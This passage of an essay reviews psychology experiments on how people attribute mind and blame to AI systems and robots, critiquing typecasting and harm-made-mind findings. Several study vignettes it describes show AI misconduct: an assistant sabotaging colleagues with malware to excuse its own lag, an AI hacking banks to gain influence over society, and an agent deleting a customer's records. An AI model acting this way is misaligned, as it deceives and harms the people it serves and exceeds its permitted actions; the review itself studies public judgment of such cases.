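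Khamitov and colleagues also cite a reanalysis that makes the trade-off look less likely. The 2007 survey had found two separate dimensions of mind, agency and experience, but its statistical method forced them to be uncorrelated. In the raw ratings, they correlated at 0.90.

This changes how to read the rotated graph, where m is overall mind and d is the lean towards acting or feeling. If the two ratings are equally spread out and correlate at r, d accounts for (1 − r)/2 of the total variation. With r = 0.90, that is 5%. The thirteen characters therefore differed almost entirely in how much mind people thought they had.

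The survey compared different entities, but everyone in the last mugging experiment judged the same one, John, so it is a closer test of typecasting. Participants who credited him with more agency also tended to credit him with more experience (the correlation was 0.62), whereas a strict trade-off would produce a negative correlation. Some of this probably reflects people who rate everything high or low, and the experiment didn't vary John's ability to feel. Even so, both figures fit the possibility that learning that an AI can suffer would raise m, and perhaps blame too.

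### Objections to the definition of morality

A common philosophical objection to dyadic morality is that it defines wrongdoing too narrowly. People condemn disloyalty, flag burning and sexual acts between consenting adults, and it isn't obvious who the patient is in these cases.

Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, answer that the template of agent and patient is fuzzy, so unusual cases don't refute it. Americans and Indians asked to name an immoral act overwhelmingly named one with a clear victim, such as murder. The more strongly people condemn supposedly harmless acts, the more they also say these acts have a victim. Gray and Schein add that a story isn't victimless just because the researcher who wrote it sees no victim.

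They also consider whether people invent a victim afterwards to justify their disgust, and reply that people associate such acts with harm even in experiments where they have little chance to justify anything. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that harm is central to how people think about wrongdoing.

It supports typecasting less, and may even weaken the case for it. If the template is loose enough to include a wrong without an obvious patient, it should also be loose enough to include someone who is both a patient and an agent. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) count typecasting as evidence for dyadic morality because, they argue, no other theory explains it. The experiments therefore have to establish typecasting without relying on the larger theory.

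### Characters who differ in too many ways

The experiments often fall short of this because their characters differ in more than their moral role. Study 4b compared Michael, a self-made chief executive, with Jeffrey, a nursing-home worker who is secretly a psychopath and enjoys hurting people. Both men are out walking on a night when a murderer is on the loose. The 35 participants who judged the danger thought Michael was the likelier victim, with an average rating of 2.77 on a scale from 1 (Michael) to 7 (Jeffrey). Gray and Wegner took this to mean that Jeffrey, as an evil agent, was harder to see as a patient. But people may think that a murderer would have more trouble attacking a psychopath than an executive.

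In Study 7, 83 participants divided imaginary pills between pairs of people. The half who handed out pills that caused pain gave more of them to Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama than to a teacher and a radiology technician. This is probably the best-known result in the paper, and the typecasting explanation is that people think heroes feel less pain. They might also think that Mother Teresa would have volunteered to take the pill to spare the technician. One participant's remark about the Dalai Lama, "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain", fits both the theory and an ordinary belief that monks have practice in enduring discomfort.

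Study 3a is the least open to this objection because its two thieves differed only in genetic sensitivity to pain, so it is the most valuable of the blame experiments to repeat.

The 2011 result also has a rival explanation, with far more data behind it. According to PsyPost's *Victims are perceived as more morally virtuous than non-victims, study finds*, the psychologists Jillian Jordan and Maryam Kouchaki ran 17 experiments with 9,676 people. A character behaved identically in two versions of a story, but in one of them someone else had treated that character immorally. Participants thought the mistreated character was more virtuous. If people assume that victims are decent, they may give them the benefit of the doubt when they do something wrong.

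This explanation is hard to reconcile with typecasting, which holds that patients seem less capable of both good and evil. It also leads to a different prediction about AI. Months of abuse by the storage company's staff might make the agent seem more virtuous and so protect it from blame. If people learn only that the agent can feel pain, that shouldn't protect it, because nobody has wronged it.

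### Which predictions have replicated evidence behind them?

The prediction that people will blame an AI more when they see it as a moral agent is the only one of the four with any replicated support. That support comes from a comparison between a man and a baby, and it doesn't extend to the claim that a heroic record doesn't protect an AI from blame.

The prediction that people will blame an AI less when they see it as a moral patient is based on Study 3a, Study 5 and the 2011 paper. No one appears to have replicated any of them.

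Both predictions about the humans around the AI come from the experiment with David on the train, in which the extra credit he received beside the orphan was only just statistically significant.

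## Does harm change how much mind people see in a machine?

All four predictions assume that people already have a view of the AI when they start assigning blame. But the incident may change that view. Someone who has never wondered whether the storage company's agent has a mind may form an opinion after reading that it destroyed the boat-repair yard's records, or that the staff had been typing abuse at it for months.

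Dyadic morality predicts that people will attribute more feeling to a machine after someone deliberately harms it. Research on dehumanisation sometimes predicts the reverse, because mistreatment is easier to accept when the victim seems barely able to think or feel. When the machine does the harm, the two theories make different predictions about how much agency people will see in it, as they did for the human wrongdoers that Khamitov and colleagues studied.

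### The robot and the scalpel

In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) tested whether people see more mind in a mindless thing after someone deliberately harms it. In their robot experiment, participants read about George, a complex social robot that can make several thousand movements and detect and show emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear. In one version, George's caretaker, Dr Richardson, regularly re-oils its circuits. In the other, he regularly stabs its sensors with a scalpel because he envies its creator.

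Participants who read about the stabbing thought George was more capable of feeling pain and had more of a mind in general. Ward and colleagues found the same with a patient in a vegetative state and with a corpse. Accidental harm did not have this effect. They called the result the harm-made mind and explained it by dyadic completion, though in this case people start with a culprit and infer a victim.

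Participants credited the victims with more self-control and ability to plan ahead, as well as more feeling, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*. That looks more like a rise in m, the overall amount of mind, than the shift along d towards feeling that typecasting predicts.

A fifth experiment, whose victim was a fully conscious adult named Sharon, gave the opposite result. Participants who read that Sharon's boss physically abuses her thought she was less able to feel pain, and saw less mind in her overall, than those who read that her boss behaved normally. Ward and colleagues concluded that the effect of harm depends on how much mind the victim seemed to have beforehand, so that harm leads observers to see more mind in things with little or none, but less in people.

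Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, note that the change in ratings could be a statistical artefact. Ratings for a robot or a corpse start near the bottom of the scale and ratings for a conscious woman start near the top, so both have more room to move towards the middle than away from it. If a disturbing story merely made people's answers more erratic, both averages would shift towards the middle. This would look as if the story had made people see more mind in the robot and less in the woman.

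### Two attempts to repeat the robot experiment

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the experiment twice, with 429 and 677 people, after registering their plans in August and October 2020. They suspected that the original effect depended a lot on George's emotional abilities, so they wrote a second description in which the robot has none. The first experiment used the original stories about Dr Richardson word for word.

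The researchers changed the stories slightly in the second experiment. Dr Richardson's envy of George's creator might have made the creator seem like the real victim, so in the new version Richardson was the creator and harmed the robot because he was bored with maintaining it. The new text also made clear that he knew he was harming it.

Participants rated the robot's capacity for pain, and 18 other mental capacities, from 1 to 7.

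| Experiment and robot | Pain, harmed | Pain, not harmed | Overall mind, harmed | Overall mind, not harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, emotional | 2.95 | 2.61 | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| First, unemotional | 2.09 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Second, emotional | 2.73 | 2.14 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| Second, unemotional | 1.57 | 1.34 | 2.17 | 2.00 |

The result for pain held up, but the effect was small. Cohen's d for the effect of harm was roughly 0.24 in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second, whereas the smallest effect that Ward and colleagues had reported was 0.38. Every average pain rating was well below the midpoint of 4, so stabbing the robot only made people deny a little less firmly that it feels pain. A sentence about the robot's emotional abilities had a much larger effect, raising the pain ratings by about 0.8 of a point in the first experiment and about a full point in the second.

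The effect of harm on overall ratings of mind did not replicate. Harm changed the rating by −0.05 in the first experiment and −0.01 in the second, and neither change was statistically significant. A change in wording can't explain this, because the first experiment used the original wording. The robot's emotional abilities don't explain why the effects were smaller than in 2013 either, because harm raised pain ratings about as much for the unemotional robot as for the emotional one. Wieringa and colleagues did ask different questions, covering a full list of capacities, while Ward and colleagues had used a selection without making clear how they chose it.

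The claim in the title, that people also dehumanise the robot, comes from a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of harm on perceived mind into a part that runs through perceived pain and a part that doesn't. The two parts add up to the total:

First experiment: 0.13 − 0.18 = −0.05

Second experiment: 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01

The positive parts are the harm-made mind. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that the negative parts may be dehumanisation, by which people justify the harm to themselves. They also consider that people may react with sympathy first and then remember that George is a machine, or that robots with feelings may make them uneasy. They acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (2022) reports a similar negative effect that remained when people evaluated robots shown in harmful situations.

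But the negative part may come from how the analysis works rather than from psychology. A story about a scalpel in a robot's sensors might slightly raise people's pain ratings without changing their other ratings. Because people who give higher pain ratings also tend to give higher ratings for everything else, the analysis predicts that the overall rating will rise too. When it doesn't, the analysis gives a negative effect of the same size, so that the two sum to zero. The simplest reading of both experiments is that harm slightly raised perceived pain and did not otherwise change how much mind people saw in the robot.

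Participants' view of Dr Richardson changed far more than their view of the robot. They thought him much less kind and helpful in general when he harmed it. They also thought the harm was wrong, about equally so whether or not the robot had emotional abilities. In both experiments they rated it as more wrong when the robot had those abilities, but the difference was not significant. If people condemned him because they saw the robot as a suffering victim, they should have condemned him clearly more for hurting the robot that shows fear. They may instead have condemned him for wrecking valuable equipment out of spite or boredom.

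### Visible wounds and kind intentions

The harm-made mind experiments combine a cruel person with a damaged victim, so it is hard to tell which affects how much mind people see. Küster and Swiderska varied the two separately in eight computer-generated pictures. Each showed a human or robotic face, with or without a burn on one side, and a hand holding either a taser or a flower towards it. The 253 participants each saw one picture and rated how much the character could feel and how conscious it was.

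The burn raised these ratings. The taser did not raise them compared with the flower, although the theory says that a deliberate attack makes people look for a mind. Küster and Swiderska note that dyadic completion could still be right if kindness completes the dyad as well as cruelty does. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) gives that idea some support, since people saw more mind in a robot when they imagined helping it. If so, "harm-made" is the wrong name, and a company whose staff treat an AI affectionately may increase the mind people see in it as much as one whose staff abuse it.

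Küster and Swiderska consider their result a replication of the harm-made mind for both robots and humans, because the burn's effect did not differ significantly between the two. Their averages support this less clearly. The burn raised the human face's rating from 4.05 to 5.37 when the hand held a flower, but by only 0.23 when it held a taser. It raised the robot's rating by 0.16 with the flower and 0.28 with the taser. About two-thirds of the total effect therefore came from the human face with the flower.

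For the robot alone, the average increase of 0.22 is a Cohen's d of about 0.16. With roughly 63 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or larger, so it neither confirms nor rules out a small effect for robots. Ward and colleagues found the opposite effect for conscious victims, whereas here participants attributed more mind to the human face when it was wounded. But participants may not have regarded a computer-generated face as a fully conscious person.

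### When the robot is the attacker

A company is more likely to have to explain harm done by its AI than harm done to its AI. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), Swiderska and Küster ran three experiments to test whether people see more agency in a robot that attacks an elderly man, as typecasting predicts, or less, as Khamitov and colleagues found with a mugger.

The first experiment used text in which a caregiver robot either attacks a man as he trips or fails to support him. The second used pictures in which the robot swings a club, stretches out its arms to help or doesn't react. The third used short animations in which a robot or a human either kicks the man in the back or runs over and kneels beside him. All three measured agency, experience and consciousness on scales from 1 to 7, but which ratings the attack lowered varied between experiments.

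| Experiment | Participants | Agency of the attacker | Experience of the attacker | Consciousness of the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 125 | Lower than a robot that failed to help | No reliable difference | Lower than a robot that failed to help |
| Pictures | 112 | No reliable difference | Lower than a helpful robot, but not lower than an unresponsive one | No reliable difference |
| Animations | 129 | Lower than a helper | Lower than a helper | Lower than a helper |

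An attack did not make the robot seem to have more agency, in the usual sense of planning, self-control and the like, in any of the experiments. The robot with the club did score higher on words such as "vigorous" and "energetic", which Khamitov and colleagues had used as a second measure of agency. Swiderska and Küster reasonably attribute this to the club, since a robot swinging a weapon is visibly more active than one standing still.

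So the prediction from typecasting failed. It is less clear that the prediction from dehumanisation held, because that requires people to see less mind in the attacker than in a robot that has done nothing notable, and only the second experiment included such a robot. There the attacking robot averaged 2.67 for experience, the unresponsive robot 2.42 and the helpful robot 3.39. The difference came from the helper's higher ratings, which may be partly due to the drawing, since the helper's expression could be read as fear for the man. In the animations, too, the gap between attacker and helper could mean either that kicking a man lowers a robot's apparent mind or that rescuing him raises it.

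The text experiment was also a poor test of a theory about intentional agents, because most participants didn't see the robot as one. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), they rated the attack only 2.86 on average, about the same as the failure to help, though they thought the attack was much more wrong. They seem to have pictured a dangerous malfunction, which would explain why they thought less of the machine's ability to control itself.

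The animations are the strongest of the three tests. Participants saw the kick as clearly intentional (the attacks averaged 6.30). The attack lowered the ratings of robots and humans to a similar degree, so the process that lowers a wrongdoer's rating doesn't seem to be limited to people. Participants also gave the robot about as much agency as the human (4.35 compared with 4.50), but far less experience.

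Participants in this experiment also rated the old man's expected suffering higher in scenes with a human (6.09) than in scenes with a robot (5.68). Swiderska and Küster suggest that harm from a lesser mind carries less moral weight, a mirror image of the harm-made mind. If so, a customer whose records an AI deletes might seem slightly less wronged than one whose records an employee deletes. But the averages combine the kicks with the rescues, and the analysis was exploratory, so the finding justifies a further study at most.

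### When one AI's sabotage counts against the rest

Software is closer to the archive incident than a robot with a club is. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had 720 people read about a workplace assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malware onto the company's equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues can't work properly, and many are told off for poor performance. In the other version, it downloads ordinary software by the standard procedure. In a second study, the researchers repeated this with 684 people and named the assistant Ezal.

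The researchers measured moral agency in two halves. The negative half was how likely the assistant seemed to do wrong, for example by breaking the law when told not to. The positive half was how likely it seemed to do good, for example by saving someone at risk to itself. Moral patiency was how far it deserved respect and decent treatment. These are the averages for Ezal, from 1 to 7:

| Judgment of Ezal | AI, neutral act | AI, sabotage | Human, neutral act | Human, sabotage |
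|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to do wrong | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Likely to do good | 4.71 | 3.16 | 4.97 | 2.70 |
| Deserves moral concern | 4.89 | 3.64 | 6.45 | 4.76 |

People seem to have concluded that Ezal was a bad assistant, which can be explained without typecasting. The rise in negative moral agency and the fall in moral patiency resemble typecasting, but "negative moral agency" in this study is closer to bad character than to being a moral agent. Typecasting also implies that someone who proves capable of serious wrong should look more capable of serious good, but Ezal looked less capable of good.

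Typecasting predicts the loss of moral concern, but so do dehumanisation and the ordinary feeling that wrongdoers forfeit some sympathy. A study could test typecasting against the other two explanations by adding an assistant that does something heroic. If typecasting is right, people should think the hero needs less concern too. If concern falls only after wrongdoing, typecasting isn't needed to explain the loss. Manoli and colleagues had only the neutral version for comparison, and they didn't ask whether Ezal could plan or feel.

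The sabotage also lowered people's opinion of AIs that had nothing to do with it. After reading about Ezal the AI, participants thought AIs in general were more likely to do wrong (3.61, compared with 2.51 after the neutral story) and less deserving of moral concern (3.65, compared with 4.28). Reading about Ezal the human did not significantly lower their opinion of humans in general. The double standard in the paper's title is this difference in how far opinion moved. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely to do wrong than humans, whom they rated at 4.15.

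Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied. Their first study supports this indirectly. The groups in that study were chatbot assistants and human personal assistants, both fairly narrow, and one bad human assistant lowered people's opinion of the others about as much as one bad chatbot did. So people apply guilt by association to humans too, but "AI" is an unusually broad category for it to cover. The AI firm behind the storage company's agent might lose customers' trust in its unrelated products, and so might its competitors.

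### What an observer may conclude about the archive agent

An observer who reads only that the agent deleted the yard's files will probably expect more trouble from it and from other AI agents, and care less about how people treat it. Both preregistered studies by Manoli and colleagues suggest this. But the assistant in those studies sabotaged its colleagues on purpose, while the archive agent was carrying out a vague instruction. None of these experiments compares an AI that causes harm by mistake with one that causes no harm, although companies mostly have to explain mistakes.

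The observer may also think the agent less intelligent or less in control of itself than before, though this expectation is weaker. It comes from two small experiments on physical robots from 2020, when few people had given a job to an AI agent, and people would conclude the same about a human archivist who threw out the wrong boxes. There is little reason to expect that causing damage will make the software seem to have a fuller mind.

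An observer who also learns about the months of abuse may become slightly less sure that the agent feels nothing. But the evidence for this small effect comes from stories about a robot with a body that somebody can stab, so it may not apply to typed insults, which leave no visible damage.

Stonehouse and Friedman report a different change. In their experiments with 2,499 people, participants more often judged that a created agent belonged to its inventor when it caused harm than when it did good. The researchers had expected this because people sometimes use ownership to express who is responsible. By that reasoning, the deletion might make the agent look more like the AI firm's property and less like an independent party.

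The AI could still get either more blame or less. In Malle and colleagues' path model, an agent is a less eligible target for blame if it seems to have lost self-control, but a more attractive target if it seems to have a bad character. The same incident can create both impressions of an AI.

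## Is an AI blamed more when it is seen as an actor?

People blame an AI more when they see it as an actor. Changing the label or verb used to describe the AI makes little difference, but blame rises much more when the AI in the story understands a risk or chooses the harmful step by itself.

Part of the prediction is true by definition. The part that needs testing is whether people blame a machine more for the same harm when they see more agency in it. To test this, researchers have to keep the harm the same and change how they describe the machine.

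### The same accident with two labels

For *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short accounts of accidents in factories, hospitals, the military and elsewhere. In one, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a sharp metal rod pierces their shoulder. Either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" is moving the rod, and the two versions are otherwise identical. Neither explains why the accident happened or mentions any decision by the robot.

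Each participant read eight accounts, four about robots and four about machines. After each one, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with six statements about the machine's agency, such as that it can exert self-control. They also rated three statements about blame on the same scale: that the machine caused the accident, was morally responsible and was blameworthy.

In the first study (145 participants), the robot label raised ratings of agency by 0.27 and of blame by 0.29. In the second (143 participants), the increases were 0.30 and 0.35. These effects are statistically reliable but small, since 0.3 is about 5% of the scale's range. The label made a machine seem more of an actor but not able to feel, because participants in the second study gave robots and machines almost the same score for experience, near the bottom of the scale.

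Dawtry and Callan then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the extra blame came from perceived agency. This multiplies the label's effect on agency by the amount that blame rises with each extra point of agency. The last number in each line is the part of the effect that agency doesn't account for:

First study: 0.29 ≈ 0.27 × 0.57 + 0.14

Second study: 0.34 ≈ 0.28 × 0.54 + 0.17

The sums are approximate because the numbers come from separate statistical models. On this estimate, agency accounts for about half of the extra blame. The rest could come from anything else that the words "autonomous robot" bring to mind, such as danger or novelty.

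The analysis assumes that perceived agency raises blame, but participants gave both ratings after reading about the accident, so blaming a machine may have led them to credit it with more agency. Dawtry and Callan considered this unlikely and didn't test it, although Spellman had raised a similar worry about blame and causal judgment. One of the three statements in the blame score was that the machine caused the accident, which a machine can do without being at fault, so the score also partly measures causation.

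Readers also learn from the word "autonomous" that nobody was steering the machine. In the case of the storage company's agent, this fact is relevant to who deleted the boat-repair yard's records, and readers may change their minds because of it.

### Does grammar alone make a difference?

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, made a subtler change. Their 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. is the subject of the important verbs. It "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, a company creates and designs Dr. A.I., and the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students then rated each party's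 responsibility from 1 to 100.

| Party | AI worded as agent | AI worded as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor predicted that the agent wording would raise the AI's responsibility rating and lower the company's. On average, the AI's rating hardly changed, and the company's was slightly higher in the agent version.

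They nevertheless describe their predictions as confirmed, based on a statistical model that also accounts for each student's experience with AI. In that model, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the story described it as an agent, while students with more experience did not (p = 0.032). The researchers had predicted this difference, but they also compared several models and reported the best-fitting ones, which makes a p-value so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 less convincing. They report from a similar model that the agent wording led students to hold the company less responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the averages.

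The experiment doesn't show that wording has no effect either. With about 60 students per version, it could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. For the AI's rating, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 13.

The two versions differed in more than grammar. Only the agent version included an explicit statement that the AI made an error, which might have increased blame regardless of sentence structure. But both versions used the name "Dr. A.I.", which presents the system as somebody who gives advice and may have weakened the contrast.

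Students' responsibility ratings varied far more than the wording could explain. Sixteen students gave the AI a rating of 0, and eleven gave it 100. The quarter with the least experience of AI gave it an average of 60, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. Most students had little experience, with half rating theirs at 10 or less out of 100. If experience does protect people against agent wording, the wording's effect should weaken as they get used to AI.

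*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run on 718 Americans between January and May 2026. Participants read seven or eight pages of news articles and other explanatory material about either language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version with human-like wording, for example about how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other half read the same content in plainer terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms.

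Human-like wording had little or no effect on these rankings, or on participants' views about jobs, safety testing and losing control of AI. The researchers used Bayes factors, which, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence that an effect is absent or small. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views did shift, so a single reading session can change opinions about AI.

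However, ranking three parties is a crude measure, because someone could blame the AI somewhat more than before and still rank it last. The rankings also concerned new incidents, which Hou and colleagues described in the same way to everyone. The experiment therefore tests whether human-like language in the news carries over to later judgments about other incidents, which is a demanding test. It doesn't test whether the language affects blame for the incident it describes.

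Dawtry and Callan may have found an effect where the others did not because their design was more sensitive. Their first study collected 1,160 judgments, and every participant saw both labels. Seeing both encourages participants to compare robots with machines, much as Gray and Wegner's questions led people to compare Michael with Jeffrey.

### Robots that understand more

Dawtry and Callan's third study deals with some of the problems in their first two. Its 282 participants read about ABTAC, a two-legged armed military robot. In one version it has advanced sensors, recognises people and objects well and needs little human oversight, while in the other its abilities are more basic. Participants rated its agency before reading about a raid in which the robot fires its machine gun in unclear circumstances and a civilian girl later dies of her wounds.

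The more sophisticated robot scored higher on agency (4.24 compared with 3.15) and got more blame (3.53 compared with 2.95). Participants rated agency before they knew about the girl, so they couldn't have adjusted those ratings to fit their blame. The researchers also left out the statement about causation this time, so the extra blame wasn't just a judgment about who fired the gun.

Blame rose by 0.58 while agency rose by 1.09, or about half a point of blame per point of agency. The first two studies found almost the same rate, 0.57 and 0.54, from correlations between people's ratings. This makes it more plausible that agency raises blame.

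But the description changed the robot's abilities as well as how it came across. A robot that recognised people well had a better chance of not shooting the girl. In Malle and colleagues' path model, this greater capacity to prevent the harm would justify more blame even if nobody thought of the robot as a moral agent. Participants still rated the sophisticated robot below the midpoint of the blame scale, and they blamed its commanding officer and operator considerably more, at about 5 and 4.7.

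In Dawtry and Callan's data, agency and blame correlated at between 0.29 and 0.41, which means that agency explained between 8% and 17% of the variation in blame. This is similar to the finding by Ladak and colleagues that perceived mind explains only 11% of the variation in how much moral agency people see in AI systems. Perceived agency affects blame, but most of the variation in blame comes from something else.

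*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) gives a better idea of which abilities matter. Kneer and Stuart told 347 people about Jarvis, a robot that manages a farming company's potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite being aware of a 20% chance that it will pollute the local groundwater. They tested whether people would attribute *mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, to a robot. They focused on recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk.

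They described three versions of the robot. The simplest has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The middle one has all of these concepts, can hold a conversation and forms hypotheses about what people are thinking. The most advanced also has something like emotions. For instance, it links distress with a low battery.

Participants thought the simplest robot was less reckless than the other two, and blamed it less. After allowing for the other factors, the robot's abilities accounted for 35% of the variation in recklessness ratings and 13% of the variation in blame. Blame did not differ reliably between the middle robot and the one with quasi-emotions. Participants rated using the fertiliser as about equally wrong for all three robots.

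People can therefore condemn what a machine does without blaming the machine, as the path model would predict. The simple robot did the wrong thing, but it didn't know what pollution was. But the story isn't entirely coherent, because it also describes this robot as aware that it might pollute the groundwater. Participants had to decide what this awareness involved, and many evidently decided that it didn't include knowing that people's health was in danger.

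Like the third ABTAC study, this one changed the robot's actual abilities. It supports the claim that people blame a robot more when it can understand the harm. It does not show whether they would also blame it more if a press release merely described the robot as though it could.

### When the AI chooses the harmful step

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the AI decides. In all of their stories, an AI hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. In the low-agency version, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In the medium-agency version, the user asks it only to make money, and the AI chooses to do so by hacking. In the high-agency version, nobody asks for money. The AI works out that money would give it more influence over society, and hacks the banks to get it.

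Between 52 and 56 people read each version. They rated the AI's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, with averages of 47, 74 and 73. The rise from the low to the medium version was 26% of the scale, compared with about 10% for ABTAC's better abilities and 5% for the robot label.

The AI also behaves worse in the medium-agency version, where it commits a crime that nobody asked for. In the low-agency version, it has the partial excuse of following an order. The 26 points therefore reflect both how people see the AI and what it did. The two are also hard to separate in real incidents, because an AI usually comes across as an actor when it has done something nobody told it to do.

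Letting the AI set its own goal added no more blame. In Kneer and Stuart's results, blame also levelled off once the robot understood pollution and human minds. Both results fit a threshold like the path model's test of eligibility for blame. Once an AI seems to understand and choose its actions, more autonomy may have little effect on blame. The upper limit of the scale can't explain the levelling off, because participants who read other versions of the hacking story gave human culprits average ratings of up to 94.

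The archive incident is closest to the medium version, since the employee supplied the goal and the agent decided which files to delete. The archive agent would presumably get a blame rating below 74, though, because hacking a bank is a crime, while deleting files that nobody has opened for two years is at worst bad judgment.

In another of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which interprets the request and works out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool more than the language model (79 compared with 70). Perceived agency does not easily explain this, because the language model did the planning. Participants may have blamed the tool more because it was closer to the theft, or because the researchers had called it "agentic".

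### Do people blame an AI as much as a person?

Many researchers have compared an AI with a human who does the same thing. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) used an earlier version of the potato story with 513 participants, in which Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew or didn't know that the fertiliser pollutes groundwater. In half of the stories, a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, while in the other half heavy rain diluted it and nobody fell ill.

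Later papers give conflicting accounts of the result. Nguyen and colleagues describe blame as "relatively similar" for the human, the company and the robot, a phrase that also appears in the original paper's abstract. Carro and Lagnado write that the robot got less blame than the human or the company.

The original analysis supports both descriptions to some extent. After allowing for the other factors, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution accounted for 22% of the variation in blame, and what kind of thing Jarvis was accounted for only 4%. The smaller effect is still statistically reliable, and it reflects how participants judged the robot. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot significantly less than the employee or the company, whether or not it had known. When nobody fell ill, the difference was smaller, and it wasn't significant when Jarvis didn't know about the pollution.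 Carro and Lagnado's summary is therefore the better one for incidents in which somebody gets hurt.

Stuart and Kneer also found that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. They call this the inverse outcome effect, and suggest that after real harm people look for a human who can be held responsible. In the preprint of *Guilty Artificial Minds* they offered another explanation, that people blame a robot after a near miss in order to teach it. But the effect itself needs more evidence. It was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), with about 45 people in each group. Their experiment with the three versions of Jarvis also compared good and bad outcomes, with a larger sample of people judging robots, and found no significant effect of outcome on blame.

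*Guilty Artificial Minds* is best known for finding that participants agreed to a similar degree that Jarvis "knew he would pollute the groundwater" whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. To check whether people meant this only as a figure of speech, Stuart and Kneer also asked how far they agreed that Jarvis "knew" in inverted commas, had information, or was aware. Participants didn't prefer these more cautious wordings for the robot, so the researchers concluded that they meant "knew" literally.

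The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The story had already stated "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed may just have been repeating it. Ratings of *knew* with and without inverted commas correlated at 0.97, which suggests that many people ignored the inverted commas. The question about desire is more revealing, because the story didn't state what Jarvis wanted. Participants tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, about as strongly for the robot as for the human.

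Other comparisons point in different directions:

- According to Nguyen and colleagues, Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in every situation they tested. Another team found less blame for the automated member of a driving team when both drivers made a mistake.
- Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, gave Chinese students a dilemma about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Whatever the decision, students blamed an AI more than a railway worker (44 compared with 32 out of 100). When the only way to save the five was to push a person off a footbridge, they blamed the two about equally.
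- Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced indifference*, had an AI or a person treat participants unfairly in a game about sharing money or work. Participants blamed the AI less. They were also less willing afterwards to give something up to punish a selfish human player.
- Carro and Lagnado cite work from 2025 in which people held AI systems more responsible than humans in everyday collaboration, and other work from the same year in which blame was about equal in healthcare.

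Some of these gaps may not be stable. When another 236 students judged both dilemmas, the 12-point gap in the trolley case shrank to less than 4 points. But the contradictions are too widespread to be only noise, and the setting matters, since being short-changed in a game is very different from reading about a car crash.

### Why a comparison with a person answers a different question

Suppose the storage company publishes one of three explanations for the loss of the yard's records: a human archivist deleted them, an AI agent decided to delete them, or someone ran a deletion tool. The prediction about actors compares the agent with the tool, whereas the experiments listed above compare the agent with the archivist.

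An archivist differs from an AI agent in much more than perceived agency. She has a job contract and a duty of care, her employer can sack her, and most readers can imagine making her mistake. Any of these could raise or lower her blame. One explanation Stuart and Kneer mention for the harsh judgments of automated drivers is that people sympathise with a human driver and forgive some of the fault. If so, the AI gets more blame than the human because people are lenient towards the human, not because of its own agency.

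People also hold robots and humans to different standards. According to Carro and Lagnado, Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. The same decision can break the rule people hold for robots but not the one they hold for humans.

If people blame an AI less than a human, that doesn't count against the prediction either. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, participants rated adult humans far higher on agency than any AI system, so if agency increases blame, we would expect people to blame the human more.

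Carro and Lagnado's hacking stories make both comparisons possible, because they also ran versions in which the AI gives the instruction and the human does the hacking. These are the average blame ratings for each role, from separate groups of participants:

| Role in the hacking | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to hack the banks | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the banks on instruction | 87 | 47 |
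| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack in order to make money | 94 | 74 |

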